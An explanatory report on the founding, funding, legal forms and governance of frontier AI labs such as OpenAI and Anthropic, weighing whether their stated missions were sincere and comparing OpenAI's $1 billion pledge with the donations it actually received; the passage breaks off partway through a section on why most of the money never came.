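# How frontier AI labs were founded, funded and governed, and whether their missions were sincere

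## The labs and the legal forms they chose

A frontier AI lab trains artificial intelligence models that are among the most capable of their time. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is the best known. Its main rivals include Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; DeepMind, a London company that is now Google's AI laboratory and builds Gemini; and xAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes the chatbot Grok. Two younger companies, Safe Superintelligence (SSI) and Thinking Machines Lab, have raised billions of dollars to join them. SSI had no product on the market by July 2026, as Exame reported in *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026). Thinking Machines Lab's founder, Mira Murati, had just unveiled a model in June and was still planning its public release, according to Observer's *Mira Murati Unveils Her Startup's A.I. Model in First Interview Since OpenAI* (2026).

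Several of these labs sought trust, talent and money by saying their mission was to serve humanity. People disagree about whether the founders meant it.

The missions mostly concern machines that do not yet exist, or whose existence is in dispute. OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and its charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Google defines it in terms of cognitive tasks instead. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares such definitions and finds no agreed one. It is hard to hold anyone to a promise about something so loosely defined. But founders can write part of the promise into the organisation's legal form, which determines who may take the profit and who can go to court if the directors stray from the mission.

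### The legal forms

A nonprofit is a corporation with a charitable purpose. It may charge for its services, pay its staff well and finish the year with a surplus, but it may not distribute that surplus as profit to owners. A nonprofit hospital, for example, bills patients, pays its surgeons a market salary and can build a new wing after a good year. It cannot pay its founders a dividend, and its donors have no shares to sell.

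The ban on distributing profit doesn't limit how much wealth a nonprofit can hold. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind OpenAI, held shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, more than the net assets of Harvard University. The figure comes from a tax filing that the New York Times obtained and that Slashdot excerpted in *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

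A nonprofit has no shareholders, so nobody has a financial reason to sue directors who neglect its purpose. American states leave enforcement to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, who can demand records, take directors to court and object when a charity disposes of its assets. Members of the public usually cannot sue, even though the charity exists for their benefit. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on the attorney general's resources and willingness to go to court. OpenAI answered to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, and both approved its restructuring in October 2025.

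An ordinary company exists to make money for its shareholders. One example is SpaceX, Musk's rocket company and the owner of xAI since February 2026. It is a Texas corporation, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public. Directors of an ordinary company can still pay for safety research or give to charity, and courts rarely second-guess them if they can explain how the spending helps shareholders in the long run. But they cannot openly put the interests of people other than shareholders first. When SpaceX bought xAI, Musk spoke of inventing technologies "to benefit humanity", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *SpaceX combines with xAI at a $1.25-trillion valuation* (2026). He may well have believed it, but such an announcement doesn't change the directors' duties or give anyone a right to enforce it.

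A public benefit corporation (PBC) lies between the two. It may pay dividends to its shareholders, but its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against a public benefit named in the company's charter and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both PBCs, as The Korea Times noted in *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026).

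Suppose a lab has finished a model, and three more months of safety tests would cost it a billion dollars in sales. Directors of an ordinary company who want the delay have to justify it by the shareholders' financial interests, for instance by arguing that a disaster would cost the company more. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) can order the tests because they protect other people. But they can also release the model at once, because the law requires them to balance shareholders' interests against other people's and lets them decide how much weight to give each.

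A PBC's duties are hard to enforce. In Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares (or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less) can sue over how the directors balance profit against other interests. No attorney general oversees a PBC as one oversees a charity. The shareholders can also vote to convert it back into an ordinary company. In practice, the form does much more to legally protect directors who choose to forgo profit than to compel others to do so.

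The last device works through the company's shares. A share normally carries both a claim on money (dividends and the sale price) and a vote on shareholder matters. A company's charter can separate these rights. Anthropic, which listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, has separated them in both directions. The International Business Times article *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes its classes of stock.

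Two special classes of stock carry votes but no economic rights. The first, "Class F", is a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, and it belongs to an entity that the seven founders run. If too few founders remain in that entity, the company eventually takes the share back and pays nothing for it. The second, "Class T", belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, and it lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors.

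Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, own non-voting shares in Anthropic, so neither can vote on shareholder matters except where the law requires it. After the listing, Amazon held 1.92 billion of these shares and Alphabet 1.79 billion, worth roughly $159 billion and $149 billion at the offer price, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026).

### Owning a company and controlling it

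In most large companies, more shares mean more votes, so a larger claim on the company's value brings more control over what it does. At the labs it often doesn't. *Anthropic IPO*, a Financial Express guide to who controls the company, lists holdings for the seven founders that total about 1.7 billion ordinary shares in September 2026, including some stock options. Together the founders have a slightly smaller financial stake than either Amazon or Alphabet, but they hold a majority of the votes.

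OpenAI's nonprofit owns about a quarter of the operating company's shares but appoints the entire board. According to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*, Musk held 84% of the votes at SpaceX in November 2026 through shares with extra voting power, compared with 20% at Tesla, his car company.

These are all examples of formal control, the legal right to appoint and remove directors or to decide a matter. One party's formal control can be subject to another's. Anthropic's trust elects most of the board, but the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they vote together, as thezvi pointed out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing. Who controls a lab therefore depends on which decision is at stake and whether somebody else can reverse it.

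Effective control is the ability to make a decision hold when staff, investors or suppliers oppose it. A board may have an undisputed right to dismiss its chief executive, yet have to back down because the staff will leave with him and investors will withhold their next instalment of money. Legal documents show who has formal control, but they are a poor guide to who has effective control.

Suppliers can also have influence over a lab, because few firms can provide the computing power needed to train a frontier model, and those firms are often investors as well. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, took a substantial stake in SSI in July 2026, and SSI expects the money to increase its computing capacity tenfold within a year, as Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*. SSI had until then trained its systems on chips from Google, whose parent also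 owns shares in SSI. Thinking Machines took a "significant investment" from Nvidia in March 2026 and agreed to install at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's hardware, roughly the electricity demand of San Francisco, according to The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Partnership Hints at Big Ambitions for Former OpenAI Tech Chief's Startup*. By September it was in talks to raise $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia, according to a report by The Information that Dina (2026) relayed in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*. A lab that gets both its money and its machines from one company has reason to listen to that company, whatever voting rights the company holds, though none of this is evidence that Nvidia has told either lab what to do.

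### The six labs compared

In the table, "first funders" are the people and firms that provided a lab's first known funding. For OpenAI, they are those that pledged money, meaning they said they intended to give it.

| Lab | Founded | Founders | First funders | First legal form | Present form | Main owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and seven others | Pledges from Musk, Altman, Brockman, Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston, Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services and Infosys | Nonprofit | PBC whose board the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints (since October 2025) | Microsoft about 27%, OpenAI Foundation about 26%, staff and other investors about 47% (October 2025) |
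| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Christopher Olah | Jaan Tallinn (a co-founder of Skype), Dustin Moskovitz (a co-founder of Facebook), Eric Schmidt and others | PBC | PBC with shares on the stock exchange (since November 2026) | Amazon close to 11% and Alphabet nearly 10%, both without votes; Dario and Daniela Amodei 1.3% each (November 2026) |
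| DeepMind | 2010 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman | Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk and others | Ordinary company (United Kingdom) | Part of an ordinary company, Google (since 2014) | Alphabet, Google's parent, 100% (since 2015; Google itself from 2014) |
| xAI | 2023 | Elon Musk and eleven researchers | Musk; then Valor Equity Partners, Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital and others (2024) | Benefit corporation (Nevada's version of the PBC) | Part of an ordinary company, SpaceX (since February 2026) | SpaceX (since February 2026), where Musk has 84% of the votes (November 2026) |
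| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross, Daniel Levy | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital, DST Global and others | For-profit company | For-profit company, privately held (July 2026) | Percentages unpublished; investors include Greenoaks, Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital, Alphabet and Nvidia (July 2026) |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 2025 | Mira Murati, with John Schulman, Barret Zoph, Lilian Weng, Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz | Andreessen Horowitz, Nvidia, AMD, Cisco and others | PBC | PBC, privately held (March 2026) | Percentages unpublished; investors include Andreessen Horowitz, Nvidia, AMD and Cisco (March 2026) |

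The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake excludes its rights to further shares, which its tax filing valued at $26.8 billion. Microsoft's 27% was worth about $135 billion at the time, and Microsoft had invested about $13.8 billion since 2019, as HotHardware reported in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*. OpenAI has since sold new shares, which reduced each stake to roughly 23%. Amazon's and Alphabet's percentages of Anthropic are calculated as if all options and convertible notes had become stock.

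xAI's entry may not last. A Nevada filing of 2 February 2026 made SpaceX the managing member of xAI's holding company, according to BetaNews' *SpaceX absorbs xAI in $1.25T merger ahead of record IPO* (2026), and by late November SpaceX was in merger talks with Tesla. Thinking Machines was preparing a round of $5 billion at a valuation of $40 billion in November, as Стаценко (2026) reported in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*, and that too would rearrange its owners.

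The size of Nvidia's stake in SSI has to be inferred. The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера* reports that SSI had raised more than $3 billion before Nvidia invested, and cites a source who put Nvidia's investment at several billion dollars. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts the total raised by late August at $7 billion. The two reports are consistent if Nvidia supplied most of the difference, but neither gives the percentage of SSI that Nvidia owns.

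Of the labs in the table, only OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and none is one today. OpenAI's nonprofit still owns shares in the company and has the right to appoint its board. Three labs started as benefit corporations. One of them, xAI, now belongs to an ordinary company, and so does DeepMind.

The six labs in the table are less independent of one another than they look. Every lab that came after OpenAI had at least one founder from OpenAI: Musk at xAI, Sutskever at SSI, Murati and several colleagues at Thinking Machines, and a group at Anthropic. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) calls the Anthropic group a "breakaway group of researchers". Some of the labs also shared backers. Musk and Thiel backed DeepMind before they made their pledges to OpenAI, and Tallinn was an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic. The table therefore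 largely records what one circle of people tried in succession, and the later founders had seen at first hand how OpenAI's legal form worked before they chose their own.

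## What would make a mission claim sincere

Registering a nonprofit doesn't show that a founder believes in its purpose, because a founder who only wanted the donations and goodwill would file the same paperwork. People who argue over whether the labs' missions were genuine or a recruitment strategy tend to conflate four questions that need separate answers: whether the founders believed the claim when they made it, whether they bound themselves to it, whether they kept to it later, and whether they profited from having made it.

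### Belief, binding, keeping and profit

Someone can believe in a mission without being legally bound to it. When Musk sued OpenAI for betraying its charitable purpose, a lawyer for the OpenAI defendants told the jury that Musk had given his money without conditions and so "does not have a charitable trust to enforce" (Michigan Public, 2026). OpenAI still professes its mission, which is consistent with denying that a donor can enforce it in court.

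People can also mean a promise and fail to keep it. In an early fundraising email to Marissa Mayer, then chief executive of Yahoo, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that he was personally donating $100,000. He didn't give the money, according to The Verge Today's *Greg Brockman is talking about the earliest days of OpenAI* (2026). He may well have intended to when he wrote the email.

An organisation can be held to a commitment it no longer wants to keep. The Hershey Trust, which holds most of the votes at the chocolate maker Hershey and supports a school for poor children, once decided to sell its stake, saying this would protect the school's finances. Wrigley offered $12.5 billion. After the local community protested and the state intervened, the trust called off the sale in September 2002 (Hwang and Lund, 2025, *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*). The trustees kept the company even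 though they had concluded that selling it would serve the school better.

Conduct that fits a mission can have another motive. In October 2022 Altman emailed OpenAI's board to propose releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. Outsiders would probably have taken this for generosity, but the reason Altman gave was that it would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funded. Willison (2026) quotes the email, which came out in Musk's lawsuit.

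Whether founders profit from a mission is the weakest evidence of whether they believe in it. Hwang and Lund argue that a purpose benefits a business mainly when employees think it is authentic, because they then work harder and need less supervision. If so, sincere founders will often profit from their mission, and may know in advance that they will. A founder can want to protect humanity and also notice that saying so attracts researchers, so a mission can be both genuine and a recruitment strategy.

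### Four accounts of the promises

Most claims by the labs' defenders and critics fit one of four accounts. The accounts differ in what we would expect to find in the founders' private messages and shareholdings, and in their conduct once the mission costs money.

| Account | What the founders intended | Private messages | Founders' equity | Conduct when the mission costs money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
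| Binding commitment | To serve the mission and prevent themselves and their successors from abandoning it | They treat the structure as fixed and discuss how to work within it | They take none, or accept limits they cannot lift | They forgo the money, even if the lab falls behind |
| Sincere aim with a revisable structure | To serve the mission through whatever legal form works best | They debate which form serves the mission and give the same reasons as in public | They may accept shares, but the shares do not drive the choice of form | They change the structure to raise money, but still delay products or refuse deals for the mission's sake |
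| Mixed motives | To serve the mission and also gain wealth, status or control | The mission and personal gain both appear as reasons | They want shares and bargain for them | They bear small costs and balk at large ones |
| Pretext | To use a purpose they do not hold to obtain something else | They discuss the mission mainly as a way to win over staff, donors or officials | They take as much as they safely can, or secure control instead | They drop the mission once it costs more than it brings in, though they may keep the wording |

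Founders who consider themselves bound by a legal structure and founders who sincerely hold a goal but would revise the structure behave identically until the structure becomes an obstacle. What they promised also matters. Founders who told donors only that they would pursue a goal can change the structure and keep their word, but if they presented the structure itself as the safeguard, changing it breaks a promise, however sincerely they still hold the goal.

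It is harder to tell founders who treat the structure as revisable from founders with mixed motives, because the same restructuring can bring in capital for the mission and shares for the founders. The useful evidence comes from cases where the lab could raise the capital without giving the founders shares. Mixed motives look more likely if the founders hold out for shares anyway, and less likely if they take none.

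Mixed motives can also explain almost any behaviour, so this explanation is tempting and hard to refute. Accepting it should require positive evidence of both motives, not just an inconsistent record. Mission drift, a gradual move away from a purpose that people sincerely held at the start, is compatible with every account except pretext.

Hwang and Lund argue that a purpose must be specific as well as authentic to guide decisions and earn trust. Specific promises are also easier to test. For example, anyone with access to the share register can check a promise that no founder will own shares.

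### Why a nonprofit form can earn trust

The leading economic explanation of why people trust nonprofits is the theory of contract failure, which the legal scholar Henry Hansmann published in 1980. Markets work well when buyers can compare products, agree on terms and check that they got what they paid for, and contract failure occurs when they can't.

Nursing homes are one of Hansmann's main examples. Residents may be too frail to judge their care or complain about it, and an insurer often pays the bill. An owner can cut staff and keep the savings, perhaps without anyone noticing. A nonprofit is not allowed to distribute those savings to owners, so the people running it have less to gain from skimping. This gives families a reason to choose a nonprofit, though Hansmann accepted that it may be less efficient without a profit motive.

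AI safety seems to fit this theory well. A donor who pays for careful research can't easily tell how careful it was, and the public can't see which risks a lab chose to ignore. But the reassurance comes from the ban on distributing profit, so the theory supports trusting OpenAI as founded in 2015 much more than trusting a public benefit corporation, which can pay dividends.

Ellman (1982), in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, objected that Hansmann had not distinguished donors from customers, and that contract failure applies only to donors. On his view, OpenAI's nonprofit form would have mattered a good deal to the people who pledged money in 2015. It should matter less to someone who pays for ChatGPT and can see whether the answers are useful, though even that customer can't judge what the lab's research might do to everyone else.

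Hwang and Lund point out that foundations also control companies whose products buyers can easily judge. One owns 99.9% of Mahle, a German maker of car parts, and others own IKEA. They conclude that contract failure can't be the whole explanation, and that a shared purpose partly replaces shareholders by directing managers and motivating staff.

*Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026), an article in the American Business Law Journal, raises a more damaging objection. Managers who can't pocket the profit can still gain from a poor product, because it takes less effort to make. Untrustworthy managers can also adopt the nonprofit form as cheaply as trustworthy ones, and if they are inefficient it costs them even less. The article concludes that the form can't be an effective signal of quality. Its argument is theoretical and concerns goods sold at a market price, so it doesn't apply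 neatly to a research lab funded by donations, but the point about cost still holds. If an insincere founder can register a nonprofit as cheaply as a sincere one, outsiders can't use the registration to tell them apart.

### When a signal carries information

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains when an outward sign carries information. An employer can't see how productive applicants are before hiring them, but can see their education. Spence showed that education can separate good applicants from poor ones even if it adds nothing to their productivity, as long as the good ones need less money, time or effort to get it.

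In his numerical example, less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers are worth 2. Each unit of education costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker ½. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y** units of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers would spend *y** to raise their pay by 1, so they won't get the education if *y** is above 1. More productive workers would spend only *y**/2, so they will get it if *y** is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups. If education cost everyone the same, they would all make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing about their productivity.

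A lab's founders gain donations, staff and political goodwill if people believe their mission claim. Giving up shares can help show that the claim is sincere if insincere founders would mind the loss more, as those who came for the money would. It is weaker evidence when founders are already rich, care more about fame or control than money, or expect to get the shares later.

The size of the reward matters too. Suppose the raise in Spence's example were 10 instead of 1. Only a requirement between 10 and 20 would then separate the groups, and a requirement of 1.5, which worked before, would deter nobody. By the same logic, a sacrifice that was good evidence when trust could bring a lab millions of dollars is weaker evidence when trust can bring it billions.

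A mission statement is close to what economists call cheap talk, a message that is as easy to send when it is false as when it is true. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a paper on international politics, explains that people can't credibly reveal what only they know if others know they have a reason to misrepresent it. Almost every lab has such a reason, since it needs people to trust it.

CSET's *Decoding Intentions* applied this reasoning to AI in 2023. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner wrote it for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, while Toner was also on OpenAI's board. CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a price, in money, reputation or political standing, if they back down. It distinguishes four mechanisms:

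- Tying hands means making a public commitment that it would be embarrassing to break.
- Sunk costs are costs that the sender accepts from the start, such as building expensive testing facilities.
- Installment costs fall due in the future, as with years of outside verification.
- Reducible costs come at the start, but the sender can recover them over time.

A founder's sacrifice of equity may belong to the last group, if a later restructuring can give the founder shares after all. The report counted Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product as an installment cost. The delay was a real sacrifice, and Toner had no obvious reason to flatter a competitor of the lab she helped to oversee. But it was evidence about Anthropic's conduct at the time and didn't commit the company to doing the same again. The Effective Altruism Forum post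 *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?* presents the case of a critic who says that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that they would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, then released Claude 3 Opus and other models that did. If the critic is right about the impression they gave, Anthropic made a sacrifice for its mission and later stopped keeping to part of it, but we still wouldn't know what its founders believed at the start.

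*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) proposes testing a signal's fakeability, or how easily someone could send it without doing what it is supposed to indicate. A year's delay to a product that is ready to sell is much harder to fake than a safety page on a website, which anyone could put up.

### A worked example

An example with illustrative numbers makes the difference between a statement and a sacrifice easier to see. Suppose that 50 of 100 founding teams are sincere and 50 are insincere, and that 90% of each group publish a mission statement. Then 45 sincere teams and 45 insincere teams have published one, so reading a team's statement leaves the probability that the team is sincere at 50%.

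Now suppose that 60% of the sincere teams give up their equity, and only 20% of the insincere ones do. That makes 30 sincere teams and 10 insincere ones, so 30 of the 40 teams that gave up equity are sincere, or 75%. As a formula:

P(sincere, given that they gave up equity) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

The probability of sincerity rises in this example because sincere founders are three times as likely as insincere ones to give up equity (60% versus 20%). If insincere founders expected to get shares later, perhaps 40% of them would give up equity at the start, and the probability would rise only to 60%. Keeping equity is evidence against sincerity. In the original example, 20 sincere teams and 40 insincere ones keep it, so a team that keeps its equity has a one in three chance of being sincere.

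OpenAI's founders held no shares in it in 2015 because a nonprofit has no shares. Their choice of a nonprofit and their lack of equity are therefore one piece of evidence, and multiplying the odds by three for each would count the same sacrifice twice.

### Several founders and a selective record

The example treats a founding team as if it had a single motive, but the members of real teams have their own. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces some of the notes Brockman took on 6 November 2017, when OpenAI's leaders were discussing whether to move to a "b-corp", their shorthand for a public benefit corporation. According to the notes, Altman cared most that Brockman and Sutskever should be motivated, and was willing to work out a b-corp if the nonprofit would make them unhappy. Sutskever had "some pref for b-corp" but could be happy with a nonprofit. After a breakfast with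 Sutskever, Brockman wrote that "we truly want the b-corp". "OpenAI's motive" in 2017 therefore combines the motives of several people, who had different amounts of influence over what happened next.

No court has decided whether OpenAI's founders were sincere. The jury in Musk's case found in May 2026 that he had sued too late, and it did not rule on the merits, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Even a ruling on his claim of breach of charitable trust would mainly have decided whether OpenAI had binding obligations and met them. OpenAI could have won or lost that claim whether or not its founders believed in the mission.

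Most of these private messages are public because of the lawsuit, and each side published the ones that helped it. Musk's filing quoted him as insisting that OpenAI remain "essentially" a philanthropic endeavour. The longer notes that OpenAI published show him asking how to "transition from non-profit" to a B-corp, or an ordinary corporation, "or something", and adding that they must "not lose moral high ground". That remark could be a sign of pretext, but it could equally come from someone who cared about the mission and knew he would have to explain the change.

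The filing also quoted Brockman's worry that if they said they were committed to the nonprofit and became a b-corp three months later, "then it was a lie". OpenAI replies that he was explaining why they couldn't honestly accept Musk's demand for a commitment, and that they never accepted it. The surrounding notes support that reading, but in them Brockman also predicted that Musk would "correctly" say "we weren't honest with him in the end" about still wanting a for-profit.

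OpenAI's post was selective as well. It leaves out a question from Brockman's files, quoted in 3DTested's *OpenAI cofounder's notes seemingly point to plan with Altman to oust Musk*: "Financially, what would take me to $1B?" On its own, the question suggests that Brockman was thinking about his fortune, but he also wrote that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert the nonprofit without Musk. Together, the two passages fit mixed motives better than the mission being a pretext, at least for Brockman.

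One partial remedy is to give more weight to passages that embarrass the side that published them. OpenAI's post includes Brockman's admission about Musk that "the true answer is that we want him out", which OpenAI had little reason to print unless Brockman wrote it.

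## Money pledged and money received: OpenAI's founding

OpenAI's early finances are easier to check than its founders' motives, because American charities have to file their charters and annual accounts with the government.

### The founding documents

Jonathan Levy, who later became OpenAI's secretary, filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware on 8 December 2015, three days before the public launch. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), sent to California's attorney general, includes a copy. The certificate gives the charity's specific purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology, and states that the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person."

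OpenAI's certificate of incorporation bars anyone from taking income or assets out of the charity for private benefit. If the charity closes, whatever remains must go to another nonprofit or to a government. The commitment to openness is much looser. OpenAI "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", which leaves the directors to decide when that is.

OpenAI was more definite when it applied for tax exemption in September 2016. It told the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) that it had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit entities and did "not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment", according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. Anyone who read the application would have expected a research charity, not a business, although OpenAI could have changed its plans later without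 having lied about them.

The bylaws gave OpenAI complete discretion over how to use donations unless its board decided otherwise in a particular case. The registration form lists three directors: Musk, Altman and Chris Clark, who was also chief operating officer. The directors elected their own successors, so a donor without a board seat had little influence beyond threatening to stop giving.

### The $1 billion announcement

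In its launch announcement of 11 December, OpenAI (2015) named nine funders: Altman, Brockman, Musk, Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston, Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services, Infosys and YC Research. YC Research was a nonprofit offshoot of Y Combinator, the startup investor that Altman then ran and Livingston had co-founded. OpenAI wrote that "in total, these funders have committed $1 billion", but it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of this in the next few years. The Future of Life Institute (2015), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published the same text that day, so OpenAI has not reworded the pledge since.

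OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how much each funder had promised, when they would pay or on what conditions. It received its first assets on 7 January 2016, so it had no money on the day it announced the $1 billion in commitments. Fortune (2015) nevertheless described the money as already given, reporting on launch day that OpenAI would spend only a tiny fraction of "the $1 billion donated".

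Brockman and Altman originally planned to raise $100 million, according to a post OpenAI (2024) published in response to Musk's lawsuit. On 22 November 2015 Brockman sent Musk a draft of the announcement. Musk replied that he wanted a much bigger number than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He thought they should say they were starting with a $1 billion funding commitment, and added, "This is real. I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*).

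When OpenAI quoted the email in the text of its 2024 post, it replaced "This is real" with an ellipsis, which makes Musk seem more concerned with appearances. But even the full email shows that he based the figure on what rivals were spending rather than on what donors had promised. His offer to cover the shortfall also suggests that the other funders had together promised much less than $1 billion, or had not yet named an amount.

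OpenAI would have found it difficult to make the funders pay. American courts don't usually enforce a promise to make a gift, but they sometimes make an exception for charities, particularly when a charity has relied on the promise, for example by signing a building contract it could not otherwise afford. OpenAI could have argued that it hired researchers because it was counting on the money. But a court could not have worked out from the announcement how much Infosys or Thiel owed.

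Musk's promise was more specific because he had offered to cover the remainder, but he set no date and made the offer in a private email sixteen days before OpenAI legally existed. The charity itself would normally have had to sue to enforce the promise, and Musk was one of its three directors. A case against him would have been arguable, but a case against anyone else who had pledged money would have been very weak.

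OpenAI treated at least one pledge as firm. In 2017 a donor promised it $20 million without conditions, and paid in 2018. OpenAI's *Schedule O*, an attachment to its 2018 tax return, explains that the financial statements counted the gift in the year of the promise. The attachment mentions no outstanding promise close to $1 billion.

### What arrived

The table compares the donations OpenAI received with the $1 billion pledge. Its figures come from OpenAI's Form 990s, the annual returns that most American charities file with the IRS, as collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*.

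| Year | Donations | Total so far | Share of $1 billion | Spending that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $13.8 million | 1.4% | $11.2 million |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $47.0 million | 4.7% | $28.7 million |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $96.9 million | 9.7% | $51.5 million |
| 2019 | $33.6 million | $130.5 million | 13.1% | $3.3 million |

By the end of 2019, OpenAI had received $130.5 million, about 13% of what it had announced. That total is consistent with OpenAI's own account, which puts Musk's donations at less than $45 million and everyone else's at more than $90 million. The nonprofit's spending fell in 2019 because most of its staff moved to a new for-profit arm. Donations from 2020 to 2024 totaled only $7.7 million.

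Even 13% overstates how much of the pledge arrived, because the returns include money from donors who weren't among the nine. One was Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation funded by Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2017 it promised OpenAI $30 million over three years. If it had paid in full by the end of 2019, everyone else gave about $100 million, or 10% of the pledge.

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. The 2017 return lists him as a director alongside Musk, Altman and Clark, and he stayed until 2021. Hoffman, one of the funders named at the launch, first appears as a director in the 2019 return. So an outside donor who arrived later had a formal say in running OpenAI before most of its original backers did.

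Karnofsky also seems to have wanted OpenAI to stay a nonprofit. In September 2017, after the founders had discussed becoming a for-profit, Altman spoke to Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between Musk and the others. She reported to Musk that Karnofsky was "irked" by the idea and might give a larger sum if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman mentioned $100 million, but Karnofsky had made no firm commitment. This second-hand account is weak evidence of how much he would have given, but better evidence that at least one major donor was willing to give more to keep OpenAI a nonprofit.

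### Musk's changing figures

Musk has given several figures for his own donations. Fortune (2023) reported that in March 2023 he tweeted that he was confused about how a nonprofit to which he had "donated ~$100M" had become a for-profit worth $30 billion. A week later he wrote that he had donated "the first $100 million". He then told CNBC that the number was "on the order of $50 million", according to The Tribune. The Tribune also reported that TechCrunch had investigated the donations and could trace only $15 million. Part of the money was hard to trace because in 2016 the Musk Foundation gave $10 million to another young charity, which then passed $10 million on to OpenAI.

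The best figure for Musk's contribution comes from his testimony in April 2026, when he told the court, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million," according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). That is about 29% of the donations OpenAI received by the end of 2019.

There are two explanations for the $100 million figure. Musk told the court that his cash, reputation and other intangible contributions were together worth more than $100 million (Michigan Public). But his deposition, the sworn testimony he gave before the trial, indicates that the figure was a mistake, according to *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026), a courtroom report. A mistake seems more likely, because people who say they have donated $100 million normally mean money.

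In October 2022, Musk texted Altman that he had provided "almost all the seed, A and most of B round funding". Those terms refer to successive sales of shares in a startup, but OpenAI had no shares to sell in its early years. The claim is exaggerated, though if all of his $38 million had arrived by the end of 2017, he would have supplied about four-fifths of OpenAI's donations in its first two years.

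### Rent and computing power

The tax returns also understate the help OpenAI received. The IRS tells charities not to report donated services or the free use of buildings and equipment as contributions. Musk paid the rent on an office building for OpenAI until 2020, two years after he left the board. Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power, may have given some of its share as computing credits, but OpenAI has not published a breakdown.

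The largest known contribution of this kind came from Microsoft, which wasn't one of the nine funders. In September 2016 it offered to sell OpenAI $60 million worth of computing power, at list prices, for $10 million over three years. The draft terms required OpenAI to evaluate Microsoft's software and "evangelize" it to other developers. Musk replied that this made him feel "nauseous". He said he would accept spare computing time as a donation, but only without a contract or promotion. Altman said he had reacted the same way to that clause, and that Microsoft had already agreed to drop it. Four days later Microsoft was offering a revised deal that either side could end at any time, and Musk accepted it as long as Microsoft didn't use it in its marketing.

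At list prices, the original discount was worth $50 million, more than Musk's cash donations. Such a discount costs a cloud company less than its list value, especially if the machines would otherwise have stood idle. Even with the full $50 million included, OpenAI had received only about 18% of the sum it announced.

### Why most of the money never came

One explanation is that the $1 billion was a ceiling and the funders would provide money as the lab needed it. OpenAI said in its announcement that it would spend only a tiny fraction at first, and it spent $91.5 million from 2016 to 2018, about 9% of the pledge. Musk conceded in court that he had said he "would commit up to a billion dollars", which fits this explanation. The lab also could not have used the whole sum straight away. In July 2017 it had 55 employees, and Sutskever estimated that expanding its cluster from 600 graphics chips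 to 5,000 would cost at most $12 million, plus $5 million to $6 million to run it for the next year.

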